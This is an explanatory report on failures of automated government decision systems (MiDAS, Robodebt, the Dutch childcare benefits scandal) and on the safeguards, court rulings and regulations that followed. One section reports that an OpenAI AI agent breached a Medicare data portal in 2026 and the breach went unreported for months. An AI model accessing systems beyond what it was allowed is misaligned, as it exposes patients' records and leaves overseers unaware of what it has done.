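When an agency has too few reviewers, the person affected may be the only one who can catch a mistake. That person often has the best evidence. For example, someone claiming benefits knows which weeks they worked, while the agency knows only what employers reported. But claimants can't correct a mistake if they don't know about it or if nobody will change the result. Both problems occurred in three well-documented failures in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands.

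### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide whether claimants had committed fraud. According to the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the system, MiDAS, ran on "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency had programmed. When MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud. The finding became final unless the claimant protested within 30 days.

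Some of the flags came from a crude assumption about wages. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. According to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's earlier ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS automatically found fraud whenever someone reported no income for a week in a quarter when they had earned something. It would therefore find fraud by a roofer who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported earning nothing in February.

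The claimants who sued said the questionnaires went to online accounts that many people no longer used, and that most people learned of the finding after the deadline. The agency's figures suggest that few people managed to object. In 2017 it reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had settled only 4,955 others from the same period, about 7% of the total. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

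| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators seem to have helped, though they may have received different kinds of cases, and a 44% reversal rate is still terrible. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the often-quoted 93% error rate comes from a first batch of more than 20,000 cases handled only by computer.

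In most of the reversed cases, the claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had often identified a real overpayment but labeled it fraud, though its records couldn't support a finding of intent.

Even claimants who objected in time could lose money. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested before the deadline. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. That September it admitted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

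The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after nearly two years. The US Department of Labor and Michigan's auditor general later criticised the system, and claimants sued the agency. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to have staff review every potential fraud case, to send findings by post as well as email, and not to collect money while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017)). The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people and refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people.

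Compensation took much longer. Michigan's Supreme Court had to decide whether people could sue the state for damages, and ruled in 2022 that they could. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped. Bridge Michigan reported that just over 3,000 people would share it. Most of the people MiDAS wrongly accused got nothing from the settlement, because it covered only those who had lost money without a chance to give their side.

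### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar assumption about wages on a much larger scale. From 2015, the government compared the income that benefit claimants had reported with their annual tax records. Where it had no fortnightly figures, it divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (These rules are invented.) A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that figure, she was entitled to only A$200 a fortnight:

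600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 200

The scheme would therefore demand 13 × A$400 = A$5,200 from someone who owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, which people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year don't have.

Recipients had to prove the figure in the letters wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Some people couldn't respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry.

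Critics were describing the fault in public by the end of 2016, but neither their criticism nor individual appeals stopped the scheme. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaged debts, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court declared a debt calculated that way unlawful in a test case.

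In 2020 the government cancelled the debts it had based on averaging and agreed to a settlement, which The New Daily (2023) put at A$1.2 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, later examined how officials had ignored the warnings. A court approved a further settlement in June 2026, more than ten years after the scheme began. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people are due compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax.

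### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a machine learning model that the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, introduced in 2013 to choose which benefit applications to check. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then checked the applications with the highest scores, but had no explanation from the system of why a score was high.

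The model only selected which parents officials would check. A rule that officials applied afterwards ruined families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority often demanded the entire year's benefit back. A missing receipt for a few hundred euros could therefore produce a debt of tens of thousands. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, and they didn't need a model to do this.

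The national ombudsman criticised one of those group investigations in 2017, three years after a few hundred families lost their payments. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered much of the rest. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, so appealing was often useless until the court changed its position in October 2019. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully. A parliamentary inquiry that December called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The state pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, but there are tens of thousands of them, and officials were still working through the cases in 2025.

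### Was learning from patterns the cause?

MiDAS and Robodebt used fixed rules, so machine learning can't have caused their errors. Only the Dutch case involved a model that learned from data, and most of the financial harm there came from a fixed repayment rule. The model may have made the harm more unequal by sending more non-Dutch parents to officials who applied that rule.

These cases also suggest that a readable rule helps people correct errors only if someone with the power to change the rule has to respond to objections. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough for anyone with a school education to follow, and critics soon explained what was wrong with it, but it ran for about three more years.

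Someone who holds the pattern view could fairly describe the mistake as a crude form of pattern-finding, because averaging replaces a fact about a person's fortnight with a figure that is true only on average. But then the objection is to penalising people based on a generalisation, which agencies can do with any technology or with none. The cases also don't show that fixed rules are more dangerous than learned models, because they are three notorious failures, not a random sample, and governments were using far more fixed rules than learned models at the time.

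### A system that failed its test

Amsterdam built a machine learning model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications staff should investigate for errors and fraud, and tested it before relying on it. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* describes the project. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 earlier welfare investigations.

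In early tests, the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers gave some training cases more weight than others, and the gap largely disappeared. The city then ran a three-month pilot in 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

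The city dropped the project that November, after spending about €500,000, because investigations had become neither fewer nor fairer, as it had hoped they would. The model's results were disappointing, but the process was encouraging because the city had said what it wanted the system to achieve and measured errors by group on live cases, and a politician was willing to accept the result. The pilot also showed that a correction that works on old data can fail on new applicants, which the city couldn't have learned from the original test.

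### What courts have required

Courts have disagreed about how much a person must be able to check. The weakest requirement comes from *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS. Eric Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the information used to calculate the score, much of which came from his own answers and public records.

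The court did impose conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also warn the judge that:

- the developer keeps the method secret;
- nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
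- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not sentencing.

Warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help a defendant find an error. A defendant who knows that one answer is wrong still can't tell how much correcting it would change the score.

A federal court in Texas took a stricter view in 2017. Houston's school district had used scores to decide which teachers to dismiss. A statistical model from the software company SAS calculated the scores from pupils' test results, and SAS kept the method secret. The teachers couldn't reproduce their scores, and the district hadn't checked them. The district acknowledged that correcting one teacher's score would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' results.

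The judge let the teachers take their claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. This seems the better approach because it limits what an agency can do with a score calculated in secret, rather than making teachers suffer for the supplier's business model.

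The Hague District Court went further in 2020, in a case about SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. SyRI was separate from the childcare benefit model. The state refused to disclose the risk models or the indicators they used, and it didn't automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The court couldn't verify the state's assurance that the system wasn't self-learning, and nobody outside the government could check whether it was accurate. Without finding that SyRI was inaccurate, the court held that the law behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the law didn't provide enough transparency for anyone to check that the intrusion was justified.

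### Five years of decisions in Barcelona

People can't detect some of the errors that affect them, however much an agency tells them about their own case. A woman who doesn't make a shortlist, for example, can't know whether similar men did. Someone needs the records of everyone the system dealt with to detect that kind of error.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an independent audit of this kind at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The agency's staff search a commercial platform, TalentClue, for jobseekers who match a vacancy, then choose a shortlist for the employer. The auditors analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

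Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The auditors then divided the shortlisting rate for women by the rate for men for different kinds of jobs. Under American guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, though Spanish law sets no such threshold.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
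|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

Women were therefore less likely to be shortlisted for jobs that paid better or offered more hours. The audit also found nobody aged 55 or over in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Either the service was missing them or someone had removed them from the records.

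The audit couldn't show whether these gaps came from the platform, the staff, the employers or differences between candidates. The records didn't include qualifications or experience, and 24% lacked the candidate's gender. Staff didn't record their search terms, and TalentClue didn't disclose how it matched or ranked people, even to the agency. Galdón-Clavell therefore calls the gaps differences in outcomes, not proof of discrimination.

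Even so, the audit is a good model for outside scrutiny because it followed people through the whole process instead of testing the software alone. It also shows why one audit isn't enough. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's result depends heavily on which year it examines. The rates roughly halved over the same period, which would shrink the gap even if the process became no fairer. The findings also appeared four years after the last decision they covered, too late to help most of the people affected.

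Auditors also need the power to make an agency respond. New York's labour department claimed that its fraud detection had prevented more than $36 billion in fraud. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) reports that when the state comptroller audited the system, the department couldn't document that figure and refused to hand over the data needed to check it. The comptroller had no way to enforce the audit's findings, and the system stayed in place.

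### When the government is the last to know

An agency can't warn people about an incident it hasn't heard of. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

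The agent wasn't deciding anyone's claim, so the breach is weak evidence of how accurate systems that do so are. It shows that the people responsible for public records sometimes have to rely on a private company to tell them what its software has done. If the effects had been serious, patients would have had about three months less to protect themselves. An agency can use its contracts to require suppliers to report incidents within a day or two. The law would have to require other companies to report, and the agency would need its own monitoring to detect intrusions that nobody reports.

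### The arrangements that were missing

Each of these failures lasted because a particular safeguard was missing or didn't work.

| Arrangement | What it requires | What it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that reaches the person before any penalty | Michigan findings that sat in unused accounts |
| Access to the evidence | The records and method, in a form the person can check | Robodebt averages that the government treated as actual earnings |
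| An appeal that can change the result | A decision-maker who can overturn the finding and have similar cases reopened | Averaged debts that continued after tribunals had rejected others |
| Suspension of harm | No collection or dismissal until the appeal ends | The seizure of Bauserman's tax refund |
| Outside audit | Complete records, and power to demand a response | The use of nationality in the Dutch model |
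| A named responsible official | One person with the authority and duty to stop the system | Three years of Robodebt after the public criticism began |
| Vendor liability | A supplier that pays for faults it helped to create | Michigan questionnaires that didn't explain the accusation |

A weak link early on makes the later ones much less useful. The chance that the person affected gets an error corrected is:

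P(corrected) = P(notice arrives) × P(person appeals, given notice) × P(appeal succeeds, given an error)

Suppose notices reach 60% of people, 30% of those appeal, and 80% of justified appeals succeed. Then only about 14% of errors get corrected. Raising the success rate to 95% would increase this to 17%, while getting notices to 95% of people would increase it to 23%, still leaving more than three quarters of errors uncorrected. Appeals therefore can't replace audits, which also cover people who never appeal.

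Dedyaev grades appeals by how well they protect the claimant. From lowest to highest, the grades are appeals that exist only on paper, appeals in which the claimant bears the burden, effective appeals that suspend the penalty, and appeals in which the state also bears the cost of its errors. Michigan fell from the second-lowest grade to the lowest once the automatic findings began. The grades reflect one researcher's judgement, but the scale is useful because "claimants may appeal" can describe very different levels of protection.

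Naming an official in advance matters because responsibility is hard to establish afterwards. In Michigan, the Sixth Circuit ruled that two supervisors were immune from the remaining claims because no earlier case had clearly established that procedures like theirs were unlawful. Australia's royal commission referred politicians and public servants for investigation in a sealed chapter, which the government published nearly two and a half years later, after the investigations had ended (Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*). Neither process could stop a system that was still running, but an official who receives monthly error figures and has the authority to switch the system off could do so within days.

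Suppliers often say that they only built what the agency ordered. Two of the contractors behind MiDAS made that argument, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected it in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022). The contractors' employees worked alongside state staff and used state email addresses, and one contractor, FAST Enterprises, had agreed to produce templates for the questionnaires and notices. The judge held that claimants could sue both companies as if they were part of the state. Those claims were still pending in June 2023. But the agency had decided to treat silence as fraud before FAST was involved, so making FAST pay for that rule would be unfair. Liability works best when each party pays for what it controlled, with suppliers paying for defects and for information they withheld, and agencies paying for their own policies.

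### Whether agencies can afford this

Officials may object that these arrangements cost more than the system saves. Letters, hearings and audits require staff, and an agency that pauses collection may never recover some genuine debts.

The cost of a pause is often small, however. Suppose the agency waits 60 days to collect a debt of $2,000. At 5% interest, the delay costs about $16, and if 2% of such debts become impossible to collect in the meantime, that adds $40. Let q be the share of appealed debts that turn out to be wrong, H the harm of collecting a wrong debt during the appeal, and C the cost of pausing a genuine one, which is $56 here. The pause is worthwhile if:

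q × H > (1 − q) × C

If one appealed debt in ten is wrong, the pause is worthwhile as long as wrongly taking $2,000 from someone does more than about $500 of harm, which it easily could if the rent is due. If 44% are wrong, as in the Michigan cases that an investigator had already seen, the threshold falls to about $70. The case for a pause is weaker when the agency has to keep paying a current benefit during the appeal, because it may not get that money back, which is a good reason to hear such appeals quickly.

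Notice and appeals become expensive when a system makes many mistakes. Wang and colleagues argued that proper appeals would use up the savings from many predictive systems. If so, part of the savings came from leaving people to live with the errors, and governments should have budgeted for correcting them from the start. Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than three times the A$752 million it pursued people for, although that includes refunds and cancelled debts.

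Low-stakes uses, such as scheduling appointments, need fewer of these arrangements. But an agency that takes people's wages or stops their benefits needs all seven, and should include the cost of these arrangements when it compares the system with the staff it would replace.

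## What current rules require before an agency may rely on a system

Governments now require some of these arrangements, along with testing and risk assessments. The main rules in the United States, the European Union, Canada, Britain and Australia differ in which systems they cover and how much an agency must do before relying on one. None sets a maximum error rate.

### The American memorandum

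US federal agencies follow rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) tells agencies to adopt AI faster but adds duties for "high-impact" uses. A use of a system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit and public services. A use can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision.

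OMB presumes that systems used for certain purposes are high-impact, such as detecting benefit fraud, assessing asylum seekers and predicting reoffending. The presumption applies only if the system's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, but must publish a summary of its reasons.

An agency must test a high-impact system before relying on it, and the test must reflect the results the agency expects in real use. An agency without access to the model can send it queries and observe the answers, or give test cases to the supplier and get the results back. The first method is better because the second relies on the supplier to test its own product.

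The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the expected benefits compared with the existing process. The comparison can be qualitative, and it doesn't have to favor the system. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency has to monitor it, train the staff who use it, and offer human review and appeals "when appropriate".

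Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do this for the systems they already used, or stop using them. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still follow the practices where it can. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

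The memorandum has some large gaps. It doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, it binds only federal agencies, and it gives the public no legal rights. It would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS, both because the system was rule-based and because a state ran it.

It also gives agencies little help in showing that a score measures what they think it measures. NIST's risk framework gives more help, but it is voluntary. As Mukundan and colleagues explain, the framework calls for evidence of validity before a system is deployed, and its guidance discusses the use of proxies for qualities such as honesty.

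### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act puts most of the testing duties on the supplier of a high-risk system rather than on the agency that uses it. The supplier has to manage risks, check that its data are suitable and test the system before selling it. Mukundan and colleagues point to a provision on the assumptions suppliers make about what their data measure, which comes close to making construct validity a legal requirement.

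The agency has duties too. Under *Article 27* of the Act, public bodies must assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Private companies that provide public services, such as education, healthcare and housing, must do the same (*Recital 96*), so a government can't avoid the assessment by contracting the service out.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force days earlier and postponed them. The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the rules for the Act's main list of high-risk uses, which includes public benefits, will apply from 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 set an August 2030 deadline for older systems that public authorities already use. Until the new duties start, people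 in the EU depend mainly on data protection law, including the right to an explanation that the Court of Justice upheld in 2025.

Legislators justified the delay by saying that the technical standards suppliers need and the national bodies that would check compliance were both late, which made the burden heavier than expected.

Another of their changes should make testing easier. The original Act let suppliers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The amended Act extends this permission, under strict safeguards, to the organisations that use those systems. Without data on ethnicity, an agency can't find out whether its errors fall mainly on one ethnic group.

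### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. It applies even to systems that follow fixed rules, so it would have covered a scheme like Robodebt. The agency fills in a questionnaire, publishes the results and receives an impact level from I (little effect, easily reversed) to IV (very serious and irreversible). At level II and above, an expert must review the system. At levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision.

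The questionnaire gives each system a risk score as a percentage of the maximum, and level III starts just above 50%. If the agency's answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available marks, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. A system at 55% would then drop to level II, where software may decide cases alone. The deduction depends on which safeguards the agency reports, regardless of how many errors they prevent.

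Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record explains what the tool is for, how it works and what part staff play. A department can meet the standard even if the tool is bad, as long as the record describes it accurately. A separate law covers automated decisions.

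The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the law on decisions that software makes alone. Previously, an organisation could make significant decisions this way only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's consent or specific legal authority. Now it generally can, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for human intervention. These protections don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in making the decision. An asylum caseworker who reads only a summary might count as meaningfully involved, although the evidence on human review gives little reason to expect them to catch an omission.

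In Australia, the second version of the government's AI policy took effect in December 2025. Agencies must name accountable officials, publish a statement about their use of AI, keep an internal register of uses and assess the risks. The Robodebt royal commission had recommended stronger measures, including a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and the government began consulting on a framework in late 2024. Under a narrower reform that takes effect on 10 December 2026, organisations' privacy policies will have to disclose the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. The term "computer programs" is broad enough to cover Robodebt's income averaging, but a general notice on a website wouldn't have told people that the government had averaged their income.

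### The rules compared

| | US memorandum | EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Canadian directive | UK standard and 2025 Act | Australian policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | The output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | The use is on a list, which includes decisions about benefits | The system makes or supports an administrative decision | Standard: the tool influences decisions about the public. Act: software alone makes a significant decision | The agency uses AI, with closer scrutiny of riskier uses |
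| What testing, and on whose data? | Tests that reflect real use; the agency can supply the cases | The supplier's own tests, on data that suit the intended people and setting | Checks for bias and other faults before launch | No set test | Risk assessment, but no set test |
| Must it beat the existing process? | No, but the agency must compare them | No | No | No | No |
| Who reviews it? | Someone in the agency who didn't develop it | For benefits, the supplier checks itself; regulators can investigate | One expert from level II, two at level IV | Nobody in advance; the data protection regulator can investigate | Officials in the agency |
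| What does the affected person get? | Human review and an appeal, "when appropriate" | Notice and, for significant decisions, an explanation | Notice, an explanation and details of how to appeal | A public record; if software decides alone, also notice, human intervention and a way to contest | A public statement |
| What happens on failure? | The agency must stop using it | The supplier must fix or withdraw it, and the agency must suspend it if it endangers rights | Sanctions within government | The regulator can enforce the Act | The policy sets no penalty |

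### A fraud score under two sets of rules

Suppose a US federal agency wants to use the fraud screen from the earlier example. The screen flags 6,500 of 100,000 claims, and 1,600 of the flagged claims are fraudulent. It counts as AI because the agency fitted it to past cases, and OMB presumes that fraud detection is high-impact. But the agency could argue that it uses the score only to choose which files staff open, and that it bases any penalty on the investigator's findings. None of the minimum practices would then apply unless the agency's chief AI officer disagreed.

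If the agency accepts that the screen is high-impact, it tests the screen and finds that one flag in four is right, compared with one in 50 files opened at random. The screen therefore looks much better than the existing process. However, the agency could use the same figures in its assessment of a plan to stop payments automatically, even though that plan would cut off 4,900 honest people. An internal reviewer would probably object. The official who accepts the risk would have to see the objection but could sign anyway, because OMB doesn't specify a test result that rules out a use.

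A claimant whom the screen wrongly flagged should be able to get a human review and appeal, possibly through the agency's existing process. But the minimum practices don't require the agency to tell people that a model flagged them. Other laws may require notice of the decision, but that notice needn't mention the model.

Suppose an agency in an EU country buys the same screen in 2028. The AI Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A screen whose flags lead staff to reclaim benefits is probably covered, though a supplier might argue that choosing which files to check is a different purpose. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, as a fraud score does.

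The supplier must test the screen against measures and thresholds it set beforehand, and state the screen's accuracy in the instructions. For a benefits system, the supplier can then certify its own compliance without an outside assessor. If it had set a threshold of 20% correct flags, and could defend that as appropriate to the purpose, the screen would pass with 25%.

The agency then assesses the screen's effect on fundamental rights. It describes how and how often it will use the screen, which groups the screen will affect, what harm could result, how staff will oversee the screen and what the agency will do if harm occurs. It sends the results to a national regulator and registers its use of the screen in an EU database. It must also tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A claimant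 who loses money because of the screen can demand an explanation of its role in the decision.

The claimant therefore gets more protection in Europe, and the agency finds it harder to argue that the rules don't apply. But neither set of rules limits how many honest people a fraud screen may flag.

### How far agencies have complied

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from the United States, where agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data, counts 445 high-impact uses among the 3,611 in the 2025 inventory. It also records whether agencies reported having each safeguard in place.

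| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

A blank doesn't prove that the agency did nothing, and many of these systems weren't yet in use. Government Executive (2026) reported that 215 of the 445 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which later said it had deployed only 90. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses also lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*.

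In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported mixed results from a survey of 28 agencies. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed systems and had withdrawn four others from use. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update and didn't respond.

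These agencies had more than a year's warning. A 2024 Biden administration memorandum contained many of the same practices and set a December 2024 deadline for agencies to end noncompliant uses, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB releases final guidance memo on the government's use of AI*.

Agencies seem to have rarely used waivers. Most didn't mention them in their inventories, according to FedScoop. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it didn't class the tool as high-impact. Waivers are probably rare because reclassifying a system is easier than applying for one. The department, for example, moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact category, which exempted them from every minimum practice. This may well have been correct, since a general writing assistant is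 rarely used to make decisions.

Other changes are harder to defend. The 2024 rules covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the current ones require the output to be a principal basis for it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across two years of inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them. Agencies justified over half of these downgrades by saying that the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The 32 include a machine learning tool that triages threats at FBI field offices. An agent presumably decides what to do about the threats ranked highest, but if nobody reads a report because the tool ranked it low, the ranking has in effect determined the outcome.

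OMB presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But an evaluator may never look at an applicant whom such a tool ranks 200th.

The clearest dispute is over whether a fraud-detection pilot at the Small Business Administration was high-impact. The agency published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, and its officials couldn't tell GAO why they hadn't done so earlier. In September its inspector general found that the inventory left out the pilot, which was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag people's loans as fraudulent (FedScoop's *SBA gets another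 push to step up its AI game* (2026)). The inspector general thought it was, and fraud detection is among the uses presumed to be high-impact, which supports that view. The agency has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 transparency records by January, far fewer than the tools departments were known to be using or planning. In Europe, the main duties have not yet taken effect.

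### Paperwork and proof

An agency can comply with most of these rules by producing documents, whatever they reveal about the system. For example, in the nine fields it completed, Veterans Affairs says it has tested its systems, assessed them and arranged appeals. The fields don't show how often a system that helps review breast exams misses a tumour.

Australia's Department of Social Services, which oversees welfare policy, publishes a statement about its use of AI. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, which uses a language model to read agencies' public statements, found that it covered all eight items in the government's standard. These include the purpose of the AI use, monitoring measures, a contact address and the date of the last update, but not an error rate. The department completed this statement before its internal register of AI uses, which was still being developed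 in September 2026. The stakes are fairly low because the department reports no AI that deals directly with the public, and its staff check every output.

None of the regimes compared here requires a trial to show that people are better off when officials act on a system's output. OMB comes closest by requiring agencies to compare a system with existing processes, but an agency can meet this requirement with a qualitative argument about expected benefits. The EU's accuracy thresholds are more exact, but the supplier chooses them, and they don't address whether people benefit.

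The paperwork still has some value because it lets outsiders ask for proof. The inspector general could object that the loan fraud pilot was left off the agency's list only because the agency had to list its systems, and Brookings could detect the 32 downgrades only because agencies had published their earlier classifications. But someone still has to ask for proof and be able to stop the system if the answer is inadequate.

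### The case for lighter rules

While an agency writes its assessments, people go without any benefits the system would bring, and the old process continues without comparable review.

Officials also find the rules hard to follow. Agencies told GAO in 2025 that it was a challenge to comply with federal policies while keeping up with generative AI. The Federation of American Scientists found that AI guidance had been added to the ordinary purchasing rules in a way that made it hard for agencies and suppliers to tell when in a purchase to assess the risks. Brookings interviewed federal technologists who described a risk-averse culture, and noted that a pilot can be obsolete before it reaches full scale. The EU's legislators admit that their own rules proved more burdensome than they had expected, which is a reason to take the complaint seriously.

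Whether a review is worth the delay depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the review finds a serious fault, H the harm it would then prevent, and B the benefit lost during the delay if the system was sound all along. The review is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious fault and the review takes six months. A tool that schedules appointments would save $200,000 in that time, but a faulty one would do $50,000 of harm. The review prevents an expected $5,000 of harm but loses an expected $180,000 in savings, so the agency should skip it and fix problems as they appear. A system that stops payments automatically might save $2 million in six months but do $30 million of harm if it was faulty. Reviewing it prevents an expected $3 million of harm and loses an expected $1.8 million in savings.

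This supports light rules for low-stakes systems, but it is a much weaker argument for relaxing the rules on fraud scores or bail. The United States already has roughly that arrangement, since its minimum practices apply to only 12% of the uses in the federal inventory. There is also little sign that the rules have slowed adoption overall. Brookings found that reported uses rose by 69% in a year, though clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the increase. It also attributes slow progress to several other factors, including a shortage of skilled staff, difficult procurement and budgets that agencies must prepare a year and a half ahead. Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact systems than any other agency, completed the paperwork for those it had deployed.

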